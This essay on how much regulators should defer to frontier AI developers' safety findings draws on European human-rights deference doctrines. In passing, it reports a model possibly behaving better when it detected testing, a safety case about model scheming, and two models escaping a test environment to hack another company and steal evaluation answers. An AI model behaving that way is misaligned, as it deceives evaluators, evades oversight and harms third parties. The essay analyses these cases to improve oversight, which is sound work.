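# How far regulators should defer to frontier AI developers' safety judgments: lessons from the margin of appreciation and other deference doctrines

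## What deference is and why the question arises for frontier AI

Deference means giving weight to another body's judgment because that body made it, not only because its reasons are persuasive. Courts defer to governments and expert agencies, and regulators defer to the firms they supervise. New laws in Europe and the United States raise the question of how far regulators should defer to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

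Suppose such a company finishes a new model, tests it and concludes that the risk of releasing it is acceptable. The regulator can accept that finding, probe it or overrule it. It will usually have fewer people who understand the model than the company does, and it may not have access to the model. In the European Union, the regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. On 2 August 2026 the Office gained the power to demand documents, run its own evaluations, request access to models and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026), published just before that date, reported that the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people, and that the Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

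Other counts differ a little. The Commission puts the safety unit at over 40 people, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 people in the safety and compliance units combined, with about 40 more posts to come in 2027. Pour Demain, a policy organisation, wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* By any of these figures, the Office is small compared with the companies it oversees.

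So far the AI Office has mostly asked for information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also reports on an open letter to EU leaders, whose signatories complained that the law's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves.

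### What counts as deference

A reviewer can agree with a developer's safety judgment without deferring to it. In May 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied on an internal survey about use of the model, and METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and a missing answer that Anthropic had counted as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone. It agreed because of its own evaluations and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field.

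One test for deference is whether the reviewer would treat the same argument differently if a stranger had sent it. A reviewer who defers would, because they give the argument some weight for who wrote it. By its own account, METR would have treated the argument the same way.

Deference also differs from delegation, in which a regulator hands over a task, or even the power to decide, so that the company's decision counts as the regulator's own. A regulator that defers still makes the decision but lets the company's view influence it. The two often go together, since an authority that delegates an inspection must still decide how closely to review the results.

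A regulator that has no power to act is not deferring either. The EU's duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. The lack of enforcement in that year therefore does not show that the Office trusted developers' safety findings.

A regulator may let a finding stand because it lacks the staff or access to use its powers. From outside, this looks just like deference. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, offer a way to tell the two apart. They distinguish "direct grasp", where a decision-maker can personally reconstruct and defend a part of the safety argument, from "warranted deference", where the decision-maker cannot do so but understands what that part contributes and has defensible grounds for trusting the people who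 produced it. They ask decision-makers to keep a register of what they do not grasp and to note whether the decision depends on each gap. If it does, the decision-maker has to close the gap, state a ground for trust or treat the gap as a reason not to decide.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company choosing a coding agent, but extending it to regulators seems natural. An overstretched regulator is deferring if it records why it trusts a developer's test results, whereas filing the results unread just lets the developer decide.

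### How closely a reviewer looks

Lawyers use the term "intensity of review" for how closely a reviewer examines a judgment. It ranges from checking good faith to deciding the question afresh. Practice involves many finer distinctions, but four levels cover most of it.

| Intensity | What the reviewer asks about a model release | What would overturn the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Good faith only | Did the developer honestly believe the risk was acceptable? | Proof of lying or concealment |
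| Sound procedure | Did the developer run suitable tests and deal with objections before deciding? | A skipped test or an ignored warning |
| Reasonableness | Could a competent developer have reached this result on this evidence? | A gap that the evidence cannot bridge |
| Fresh decision | Is the risk acceptable? | The reviewer's own contrary view |

Further down the table, the reviewer defers less and the review takes more resources. The order is approximate, because a thorough examination of procedure can be harder to pass than a quick check of whether the result was reasonable. The levels also interact, because in process-based review the quality of the procedure affects how far the reviewer accepts the result.

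METR's work illustrates the lower half of the table. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work or oversight. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but objected that several supporting claims were weak and that the model might have behaved better because it detected that it was being tested. This is close to review for reasonableness. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is nearer to a fresh decision, because METR made its own assessment of the risk from AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. However, METR cannot block a release, and it depends on the companies' willingness to take part.

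### What developers give a reviewer to read

The broadest document is the safety framework, a developer's written policy on how it assesses severe risks, how much risk it accepts and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. METR compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. Anthropic, for example, set one threshold at the point where a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use weapons of mass destruction. Nine frameworks gave conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

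Developers run model evaluations to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. These include sets of tests, trials with human users, and attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model. Developers usually publish a summary at release in a system card, which also describes the model's intended uses and known limits.

A safety case goes further by giving a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the practice's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective defines "safe enough". In the paper's sketch, the system must stay below a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more. The argument breaks that objective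 into smaller claims, such as that the model lacks the skills to help with any attack on that scale. Evidence such as test results supports each claim. The scope lists the conditions under which the case holds and when the developer must write a new one. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to rebut it.

Buhl and colleagues describe three stages for a safety case. The developer writes it, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a decision-maker such as the board or a regulator uses it to give or refuse approval. Sometimes a regulator is both reviewer and decision-maker, as in nuclear power, where it must approve the case before it grants a licence. For frontier AI, the review is often optional. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its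 public mission, could have asked for an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report and had not done so.

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. It argued that a model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that tests indicated Gemini did not have what was needed. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the case and reported in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They found that the document did not define "severe harm", and they could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. They also disputed that severe harm requires such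 stealth, citing a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024 without anyone needing stealth to get it through.

Thirty-six people provide 432 person-months a year, roughly enough for a hundred reviews of that size if they did nothing else. So headcount alone does not force the AI Office to take written arguments on trust. Access to information may matter more. The DeepMind reviewers worked mainly from published material, on one kind of risk from one model, and never saw the hazard analysis that would normally support a safety case. A regulator that wanted to repeat the tests or decide the whole question itself would also need far more people.

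A regulator can also defer on two separate matters: how much risk is acceptable, and whether a given model stays within that limit. Other industries keep them apart. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturer, sets the limit, which is that a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing may occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with frontier AI, where developers choose their own thresholds and mostly express them as capabilities instead of as the likelihood and severity of harm. A regulator that accepts a developer's framework without question has therefore already deferred on how much risk is acceptable before it reads the safety case.

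### Why defer, and why not

The main argument for deference is that developers learn about their models earlier than anyone else, and some of what they know is tacit and hard to pass on even under a duty to share it, as Buhl and colleagues note. Outside review can also be slow. The review of DeepMind's case appeared in April 2026, when Google had already moved on to newer models. Finally, a regulator that knows too little may block a safe and useful model, or write a rule that locks in a poor safeguard and leaves developers no reason to look for a better one.

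These are good reasons, but they mostly concern facts about the model. They do not show that a developer has special insight into how much danger other people should have to live with. Google DeepMind conceded something like this when it wrote, in a passage that the outside reviewers quote, that whether a harm is severe "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide" but one for society.

Against deference stands, first of all, the developer's interest in the answer. A company earns money by releasing models, and people who write the case for their own product tend to notice what supports it. The DeepMind reviewers name both conflicted incentives and confirmation bias as grounds for outside review. (How far developers' findings have in fact held up is a separate question, and an empirical one.)

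Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can also creep upward unnoticed when developers measure a new model's risk against a baseline such as a competitor's model. Suppose each release is allowed to carry up to 10% more risk than the last model on the market. If every release uses the full allowance, risk after ten releases will be about 2.6 times its original level (1.1^10), even though every developer honestly and correctly found that its model met the standard. Checking each developer's good faith, or even its reasoning, would not catch this increase, so somebody has to assess risk across the whole market.

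A developer's safety judgments can also affect outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to their own evaluation. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran the test. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained to The Next Web that legislators had learned of the episode from a corporate blog.

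The hardest objection to deference may be that some mistakes cannot be undone. Deference is easier to defend when a reviewer can wait, see what happens and step in later. In both of its reviews of Claude Opus 4.6, METR relied partly on evidence from after release. It said of the sabotage report that it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A regulator that must decide before release does not have this evidence. Stepping in later may achieve little if the harm is a large loss of life, or if the company has published the model's weights for anyone to copy.

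Deference can also widen the knowledge gap that justified it. Buhl and colleagues caution that regulators who rely on safety cases may depend on industry for information and build less expertise of their own.

### Borrowing from older doctrines

The older doctrines of deference developed between different kinds of institutions. The European Court of Human Rights leaves states a "margin of appreciation", some room to decide how to respect or limit the rights in the European Convention. American courts have deferred to agencies on the meaning of statutes, and to officials on national security. Aviation and bank regulators have relied on engineers and risk models inside the firms they oversee. Of these examples, only aviation and bank regulation resembles AI regulation in that the regulator is dealing with a private company that has a product to sell.

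A state can ask a court for deference partly because its government answers to voters, and an agency can point to the legislature that gave it its task. An AI company can do neither, so its claim to deference has to rest on its expertise, the quality of its procedures or its record. No published work appears to apply the margin of appreciation in full to AI developers. The comparison is an analogy that needs testing case by case, by asking why the reviewer deferred, which procedures the deference depended on, what led the reviewer to withdraw it and whether the party that lost it ever won it back.

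## How wide a margin the European Court of Human Rights leaves to states

The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, decides whether states have respected the European Convention on Human Rights. It hears a complaint only after the person has taken it through their own country's courts, and it does not normally rehear questions of fact or national law. When it finds a violation, its judgment binds the state. The state usually chooses how to comply, under the supervision of the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments.

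Many Convention rights allow exceptions. A state may restrict freedom of expression, for instance, if the restriction has a basis in law, pursues an aim that the Convention lists (such as public safety or the protection of morals) and is "necessary in a democratic society". Most disputes are about necessity, which the court assesses with a proportionality test. It asks whether the restriction meets a "pressing social need" and is proportionate to its aim, and whether the state has given "relevant and sufficient" reasons for it. The margin of appreciation is the discretion a state has in answering these questions. Mahoney (2013), in *The Relationship Between the Strasbourg Court and National Courts*, a lecture he gave while serving as the court's British judge, explained that the court looks less closely when the margin is wider.

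The doctrine grew out of cases about emergencies. Article 15 of the Convention lets a state suspend some rights during a war or other public emergency, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. In 1956 Greece complained about British emergency measures in Cyprus. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened cases for the court, allowed Britain some discretion in judging what the situation required. In the court's first case, about detention without trial in Ireland, the Commission's president, Humphrey Waldock, argued that a government keeping order has to weigh complex and conflicting considerations, and that the court should therefore uphold its assessment if it was at least on the margin of the government's powers. In 1968 the court extended the idea beyond emergencies, in a dispute about the language of teaching in Belgian schools.

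### A schoolbook and a newspaper article

The classic statement of the doctrine is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Handyside v. the United Kingdom* (1976). Richard Handyside, a London publisher, bought the British rights to *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish reference book for schoolchildren aged twelve and over. Of its 208 pages, 26 dealt with sex. In 1971 the police seized about 1,200 copies, and a magistrates' court convicted Handyside of possessing obscene books for sale and fined him £50. On appeal, seven expert witnesses for the prosecution and nine for Handyside disagreed widely, and the court upheld the conviction. The authorities then destroyed the books.

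In Strasbourg, the British government and most of the Commission wanted the court to check only that the English judges had acted reasonably, in good faith and within their margin. A minority of the Commission wanted it to judge the book directly against the Convention. The court took a middle course. It would ask whether the English courts' reasons were relevant and sufficient, reading their decisions in the light of the whole case, including the book and Handyside's evidence, but it would not take those courts' place.

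The court found no violation, by 13 votes to 1. It saw no uniform European conception of morals and thought views on the subject were changing fast. It considered state authorities, through their "direct and continuous contact with the vital forces of their countries", better placed than an international judge to say what morals required. The book had circulated freely in most member states, but the court did not hold this against Britain, because the margin exists to allow such differences. The court also said that the margin "goes hand in hand with a European supervision", which covers both the aim and the necessity of a measure and applies even to the decisions of independent courts.

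The British authorities' advantage in this case was their knowledge of British society rather than technical skill, since the experts had disagreed and the English judges had found one side more convincing. A frontier developer is in nearly the opposite position, because it knows its model very well but has no special knowledge of what the public will tolerate.

Judge Mosler, who cast the only dissenting vote, accepted Britain's view of what morals required but objected that the measures could not work. The police had missed about 18,800 of the 20,000 copies, and nothing in the file suggested that anyone had tried to stop the rest. He would have excused a failure that the authorities could not have prevented, but they could have prevented this one. A reviewer can ask whether the chosen means could achieve the aim without taking a position on the aim itself.

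Three years later, the European Court of Human Rights allowed a narrower margin in Sunday Times v United Kingdom (1979). The newspaper had drafted an article on whether Distillers, the company that marketed thalidomide in Britain, had been negligent. Many families of children harmed by the drug were still suing or negotiating with the company. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, banned the article because it would prejudge a pending case. The European Court found, by 11 votes to 9, that the ban violated freedom of expression.

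Britain's aim this time was to protect the authority of the judiciary, which the court called a "far more objective notion" than morals. European states largely agreed on what it involved, so the court could supervise more closely. It added that a state does not escape its control merely by acting reasonably, carefully and in good faith. The court noted that the draft was moderate and gave arguments on both sides, that a national campaign had already aired the issue, and that the families had a vital interest in the information. An English court had lifted the ban in 1976 while some of the litigation was still going on, and the judges wondered why it had ever been necessary. EachOther notes that Parliament later changed the law through the Contempt of Court Act 1981.

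The nine dissenters thought that the margin applied above all to "the evaluation of the danger" and the choice of measures to avoid it, because national authorities knew the local facts and could better foresee how they would develop. A developer that asks a regulator to accept its risk assessment makes much the same argument. The majority answered that a state has less room when other states share a standard against which to check its judgment. By that reasoning, a developer's margin should shrink as tests of dangerous capabilities become more standard, even if the developer still knows more than anyone else.

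### What makes the margin wider or narrower

Five considerations recur in the case law.

The width of the margin depends partly on which right is at stake. It is usually narrow for rights that are central to a person's identity or private life. In Handyside, the court reviewed the same seizure more strictly under freedom of expression than under the publisher's right to property. At the time, it read the property clause as making states the sole judges of whether such a control was necessary, so on that complaint it checked only that the seizure was lawful and had a proper purpose.

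The width of the margin also depends on how serious the interference is. In the Sunday Times case, the ban was broad enough to cover a planned book and the passing of research to a member of parliament, and the court said this breadth called for particularly close scrutiny.

The court leaves states a wider margin when they disagree on an issue than when they agree. The margin also depends on the state's aim, and states have more room to protect morals than to protect the authority of courts. States get more room, too, where a decision needs expertise or local knowledge that the court lacks, as in much environmental, economic and social policy.

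These considerations can conflict, and the court has no formula for combining them. Andrew Legg, a legal scholar whose 2012 book defends the doctrine, divides them into two groups. According to *Rethinking the Two Margins of Appreciation* (2016), he counts only democracy, consensus and expertise as reasons to defer, because they concern who is deciding. He thinks the right at stake and the type of case concern the merits, and determine how much influence the reasons for deference can have. The distinction suits AI regulation well. A developer can cite its expertise as a reason for deference, but the possible size of a disaster limits how much weight regulators should give that reason.

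Consensus and seriousness both counted against Britain in *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008). The police had kept the fingerprints, cell samples and DNA profiles of two people after one was acquitted and prosecutors dropped the case against the other. The law let them do so indefinitely. An English judge had defended keeping the samples as well as the profiles, partly because the police could reanalyse them as techniques improved. In the House of Lords, Lord Brown found the benefits of the database "manifest" and the objections "threadbare", according to the legal magazine Counsel.

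The Strasbourg court unanimously found a violation of the right to respect for private life. It objected to the blanket nature of the power and noted that England, Wales and Northern Ireland appeared to be alone in Europe in indefinitely keeping such material taken from anyone suspected of a recordable offence. The government had argued that Britain was ahead of other countries in using DNA. The court answered that any state claiming a pioneer role in new technologies bears special responsibility for "striking the right balance", in the words of the court's factsheet *New technologies*.

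The remark concerned a government's use of a technology on its own population, and the court did not define what the special responsibility requires. Reading it as a rule for companies would be a stretch. But the reasoning bears on a claim that frontier developers could easily make, that nobody else has enough experience with such models to question the developers' judgment. The court expected more care from Britain because it was first, with no settled practice elsewhere to show that it had the balance right.

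### Climate targets and the means of reaching them

Two of these considerations conflict on climate change. The science and policy are complex, which favours a wide margin, but the possible harm is enormous, which favours a narrow one. In *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights split the margin in two.

An association of more than 2,000 Swiss women, with an average age of 73, brought the case. They argued that heatwaves threatened their health and that Switzerland was doing too little to limit warming. In 2016 the association and some of its members had asked the Swiss authorities to act, but a government department and two levels of courts rejected the request without examining its merits. On 9 April 2024 the Strasbourg court found by 16 votes to 1 that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family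 life, and unanimously that it had denied the association access to a court, as JURIST's *ECHR rules Switzerland violated human rights in climate change case* (2024) reported.

The court held that states have a reduced margin on whether to commit themselves to fighting climate change and on setting adequate targets. They keep a wide margin on the means, including operational choices and policies, because they have to weigh their own priorities and resources. The court reduced the margin on commitments and targets because the harm is grave and may become irreversible, the evidence for it is strong, and action is urgent. It also noted that emissions harm people beyond the borders of the state that allows them, that states had a poor record of acting over several decades, and that they had already accepted the goal of carbon neutrality in international agreements.

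Switzerland kept some freedom even on targets. The court said that the temperature goal in the Paris Agreement was not enough by itself to determine whether one country had done enough, since each must define its own path. But the path had to lead to net neutrality, in principle within about three decades. To decide whether a state has stayed within its margin, the court asks whether the authorities had due regard to five needs. The right-hand column of the table is an analogy, since the judgment does not mention AI.

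| What the court looks for from a state | A possible counterpart for a frontier developer |
|---|---|
| A date for carbon neutrality and a total carbon budget, or an equivalent way of quantifying future emissions | A stated limit on acceptable risk, in terms that an outsider can check |
| Intermediate targets and pathways that could meet the overall goal | Earlier thresholds that trigger safeguards before a model reaches the limit |
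| Evidence that the state is meeting its targets | Test results for each threshold |
| Targets kept up to date with the best available evidence | Revised thresholds when tests or incidents show that the old ones were wrong |
| Timely, appropriate and consistent action | Working safeguards before release, and the same rules for every model |

The court assesses the five together, so a failure on one need not be decisive. It also considers whether the public could see the relevant information and have its views taken into account. This is part of a wider practice of giving more room to states that decide through good procedures.

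Switzerland failed on several of the five points. A law in force since 2013 had required it to cut emissions by 20% from 1990 levels by 2020. A government assessment in 2009 had found that industrialised countries needed to cut theirs by 25 to 40%. Switzerland missed even the 20% target, with an average reduction of about 11% between 2013 and 2020. In 2021 voters rejected a law that would have halved emissions by 2030. Parliament then set targets up to 2024, and a later act set targets from 2031 onwards, leaving none for 2025 to 2030.

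Switzerland also had not calculated a carbon budget, the total amount it could still emit. The government said there was no established method for doing so. The court was not convinced, and pointed out that Germany's constitutional court had rejected a similar argument. The association had itself estimated that, under the planned cuts, Switzerland would by around 2034 use up its share of a budget that gave a 67% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

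The referendum did not excuse the gap, because the court held that Switzerland had to have adequate rules however its constitution organised lawmaking. Critics see this as judges overriding voters, but Eckes (2025) argues in *Strengthening democracy beyond majoritarianism* that the ruling strengthens participation and deliberation by giving associations better access to courts and making governments quantify what they are doing. Either way, if a popular vote could not excuse missing targets, a company board's approval is a weak excuse for a missing risk limit.

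Judge Eicke, the only dissenter on private and family life, doubted that the court had the capacity for this kind of supervision. Switzerland's latest report to the United Nations climate body ran to 297 pages. The team that reviewed its previous submissions had 21 experts in six fields, and the court has no comparable team. He also warned that litigation could distract governments and slow them down.

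The majority largely avoided the problem Eicke described. The parties disagreed about several studies of Swiss climate policy, but the court left that dispute unresolved because it only had to see that Switzerland had no budget, had no target for some years and had missed an earlier target. An AI regulator with few technical staff could make similar checks on a safety framework, but these checks catch gaps and missed targets much better than errors. A developer with a complete set of thresholds and reports might pass even if its tests were measuring the wrong thing, and a regulator needs people who can examine the tests to find that out.

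The court left the remedy to Switzerland, under the supervision of the Committee of Ministers, because it thought the two were better placed to choose specific measures. In August 2024 the Swiss government criticised the ruling and said it already met the judgment's climate-policy requirements, though it continued to take part in the supervision, according to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*. A party that is free to choose how it complies can therefore argue that it has already done enough.

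### What the split implies for AI thresholds and safeguards

If a regulator applied the same split to frontier AI, it would closely scrutinize how much risk a developer is willing to accept but give the developer considerable freedom in how to stay below that level. That freedom would suit developers' expertise, since their engineers may well be the best judges of whether to filter training data, restrict access or monitor use. Several of the court's reasons for a reduced margin also apply to AI, since a disaster could be severe and irreversible, and could harm people far from the company that caused it.

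Agreement on the goal is harder to find for AI. The court could rely on the Paris Agreement and on commitments that states had already made, but no equivalent figure exists for acceptable AI risk. Under Handyside, disagreement about a standard widens the margin, but the disagreement there was between states, each of which answered to its own population. A company does not speak for a population in that way. Disagreement about acceptable AI risk is thus a reason to leave the choice to legislatures rather than to developers. It also means somebody has to set a public limit before a regulator can hold a developer to it.

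A second difficulty is that aims and means can be hard to separate. Switzerland treated the carbon budget as a question of method. The court let Switzerland choose the method but required some form of quantification, "through a carbon budget or otherwise". The same problem arises with AI thresholds, such as Anthropic's threshold for a model that could "significantly" help people to make weapons of mass destruction. Choosing a test for this looks like a question of means, but if the company decides what counts as "significantly" after seeing the results, it is in effect choosing how much risk to accept. A regulator could let the developer pick the test but require it to set the failing score in advance.

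The biggest difference is that emissions can be counted. A court can give a state wide freedom over its means if, a few years later, it can compare an 11% cut with a 20% target. A regulator can't check a limit on the risk of rare disasters this way. Suppose the limit is a one-in-ten-million chance of disaster per year, as in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, and the true chance is one in a thousand. The developer's risk is ten thousand times the limit, yet it has about a 99% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster (0.999^10). A clean record would therefore give the regulator almost no evidence about whether the developer was within the limit.

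So a regulator that copied the Strasbourg court's wide margin on means would defer more than the court did. To avoid this, it would have to ask Mosler's question of whether each important safeguard could work, given what it has to stop. A developer could reasonably have more freedom where a safeguard produces results that can be counted, such as how often expert testers get past a filter. Where it doesn't, the regulator has to examine the safeguard itself.

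The carbon budget may also be useful for reasons that have little to do with the margin. It limits total emissions, and a similar limit for AI would address the upward creep in risk that Ziosi and colleagues warn about, although companies would surely argue about their shares, as countries do.

### Whether the margin is too unpredictable or too lenient

Lawyers have long complained that the doctrine is unclear. According to *Rethinking the Two Margins of Appreciation*, commentators have failed to explain it satisfactorily and agree on little except that the court should say more about its limits and the reasons for it. The legal philosopher George Letsas argued in 2006 that the court uses the same phrase for two conclusions. Sometimes it means that the applicant did not have the right they claimed, and sometimes that the court will not review the state's decision. A reader may therefore be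 unable to tell whether the court agreed with the state's decision or declined to review it.

Others worry that the doctrine is too lenient. Antônio Cançado Trindade, a former judge of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, objected that it assumes truly democratic states with independent courts, and that one could no longer assume this of every state in the European system. Deference based on an assumption about the other party can continue after the facts that justified it have changed.

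Mahoney, who favours the doctrine, admitted that the judges are far from a consensus on how to apply it. Some want strong reasons before they replace a national court's careful assessment with their own. Others fear abdicating their responsibility and prefer to consider each case afresh. The outcome of a case can depend on this disagreement, as in the Sunday Times case, where the judges split 11 to 9 and both sides relied on the same passages of Handyside.

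Legg answers the charge of leniency by arguing that the court only gives weight to a state's view and always remains free to reject it. *Rethinking the Two Margins of Appreciation* objects that this does not describe everything the court does. On questions of fact and national law, for example, the court usually defers completely, because it was not set up as a further court of appeal. But the results do not suggest that the court is generally lenient. In S. and Marper it ruled unanimously against a policy that British judges had strongly defended, and after KlimaSeniorinnen critics complained that it had gone too far.

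The complaint about predictability is harder to answer. The five considerations explain fairly well why Handyside lost and the Sunday Times won, but a lawyer in 1978 could not have used them to predict the outcome of the second case. A court that decides one case at a time may have to accept that unpredictability. A regulator can be more predictable, because it can announce in advance which findings it will examine closely and record in each decision whether it agreed with the developer or deferred to it.

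## When the Strasbourg court defers because the procedure was good

Over the past two decades, the Strasbourg court has given more room to states that decided carefully, an approach lawyers call process-based review. A state can control how carefully it decides, but it can do little about most of the other considerations that set its margin, such as which right is at stake or whether other states agree.

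*Process-based review in the 'age of subsidiarity'* (de Londras, 2024), a speech to the court's judges, distinguishes this kind of review from the ordinary right to a fair procedure. Besides asking whether the complainant received a hearing she was owed, the court asks whether the authorities made their decision in the right way, and uses the answer to help decide whether they respected some other right, such as privacy or free speech. The idea would clearly appeal to an AI regulator with few technical staff, since checking how a developer reached a finding usually takes less work than reproducing it.

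### Night flights at Heathrow

An early and much-cited example is the European Court of Human Rights' decision in *Hatton and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2003). Until 1993 the British government limited night flying at Heathrow by capping the number of take-offs and landings. It then switched to a quota in which louder aircraft counted for more, so an airline could fly a few loud planes or more quiet ones. Eight residents complained that the noise became much worse. One of them, Ruth Hatton, said aircraft woke her at around 4 a.m. if she did not wear ear plugs. Her doctor prescribed antidepressants, and in 1997 she moved house.

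In the summer of 1991, researchers working for the government measured sleep disturbance in 400 people living near four English airports. They found that people woke about 18 times a night without any aircraft noise, and that even many noisy flights added very little to this, although 2 to 3% of the subjects were over 60% more sensitive than average. But the study did not cover people whom the noise kept from falling asleep. The government also had not commissioned independent research into what night flights were worth to the economy.

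In 2001 a Chamber of seven judges relied on these gaps to find, by 5 votes to 2, that Britain had violated the right to respect for private life and the home. The Chamber wanted "a prior specific and complete study" to find the solution that least burdened residents' rights. The government asked for a rehearing before the Grand Chamber, a panel of 17 judges that hears the most important cases. In July 2003 the Grand Chamber reversed the finding by 12 votes to 5.

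The two panels disagreed more about what the government had to show than about the evidence. The Grand Chamber treated the scheme as general social and economic policy, for which states have a wide margin, and asked only whether Britain had struck a fair balance. A state needs a study comparing the options to show that it found the least burdensome solution, but it can show with less evidence that its choice falls within a reasonable range.

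The Grand Chamber still required "appropriate investigations and studies", but not "comprehensive and measurable data" on every aspect of the problem. It pointed out that Heathrow had restricted night flights since 1962 and that the authorities had monitored the effects throughout. Each scheme lasted at most five years, so that the next could take account of new research. In January 1993 the government had published its proposals, including the sleep findings, and sent them to groups representing airlines and residents. Residents could respond, and could go to court if the government ignored them. The final scheme was also stricter than the proposal, because it counted even the quietest aircraft towards the quota.

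Britain could decide on incomplete data partly because it would have to decide again within five years. An AI regulator could likewise accept less complete evidence for a permission that expires, such as a release to a limited group of customers for six months. This reasoning would not apply to a decision that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights.

Five judges dissented on this point. They objected that the government had based its economic case on reports prepared by the aviation industry, had made no serious attempt to measure the effect on the applicants' sleep, and had not shown that it had explored alternatives such as more distant airports. The majority thought it reasonable to assume that night flights contributed at least something to the economy, and found it hard to separate the industry's interests from the country's. That is a weak answer, because a contribution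 of "something" might still be too small to justify the noise. It would be weaker still in AI regulation, where much of the evidence about a new model comes from the company that wants to release it. Wide consultation does not solve this problem if everyone consulted has to rely on the company's figures.

The residents did win on a different point, with the Grand Chamber holding by 16 votes to 1 that Britain had denied them an effective remedy. At the time, English judges could ask whether the scheme was irrational or unlawful, but not whether any increase in night flights was a justified limit on the residents' rights. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the judgment, where the majority counted access to those same courts as a safeguard. Still, it is sensible for a distant reviewer to look less closely if a nearer one has already examined the right question.

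### Prisoners' votes and political advertisements

Two other British cases show more directly what a legislature can gain by deliberating, or lose by failing to.

John Hirst, who was serving a life sentence for manslaughter, challenged a law that stopped almost all convicted prisoners from voting. In *Hirst v. the UK* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights found that this violated the right to free elections. The ban affected 48,000 prisoners, with sentences from one day to life, and criminal courts did not mention it when sentencing. The government asked the court to respect Parliament's choice, but the court found no evidence that Parliament had ever weighed the competing interests or considered whether a blanket ban was proportionate.

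The vote was 12 to 5. *Joint dissenting opinion of Judges Wildhaber, Costa, Lorenzen, Kovler and Jebens* (2005) stressed that the court had originally read the election clause as giving individuals no direct rights. It also said that an international court should not tell parliaments how to legislate.

Animal Defenders International, a campaign group, wanted to run a television advertisement about the treatment of primates. British law banned paid political advertising on television and radio, and defined "political" broadly enough to cover campaign groups as well as parties. In April 2013 the Grand Chamber upheld the ban by 9 votes to 8. Britain had seemed likely to lose, because the court had ruled against Switzerland over a very similar ban in 2001, and states normally have a narrow margin when they restrict speech on matters of public interest.

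The judgment, reproduced on the legal database lagen.nu, details how Britain had scrutinised the ban. An official committee reviewed it in 1998 and supported it. After the Swiss ruling, ministers published a draft law with a note on what that ruling meant for the ban, and later disclosed their legal advice. Parliament's human rights committee, the Electoral Commission and the television regulator all examined the proposal and favoured keeping the ban. Parliament passed the law in 2003 with no votes against. The High Court and the House of Lords then tested the ban against the Strasbourg case law, and every judge in both courts found it proportionate. The Grand Chamber gave "considerable weight" to these "exacting and pertinent reviews".

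Judge Nicolas Bratza, who voted with the majority, noted that in Hirst, by contrast, nobody had independently examined the issues and Parliament had held no recent substantive debate on the ban.

Parliament had debated the advertising ban and not the prisoner voting ban, but that difference alone does not explain why the court upheld only the first. The advertising ban was narrower in effect, since the group could still use newspapers, posters and the internet. European states also disagreed about political advertising, and 19 of the 34 that the court surveyed prohibited it in some form. The dissenters in Animal Defenders thought the court had decided Hirst mainly because prisoners were not considered individually, with the missing debate as an extra reason. Later events partly support their reading. In 2011 the House of Commons debated prisoner voting and voted 234 to 22 to keep the ban,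 but the court kept finding violations because the law had not changed. Still, the court upheld the advertising ban by only one vote, so Parliament's scrutiny could easily have decided that case.

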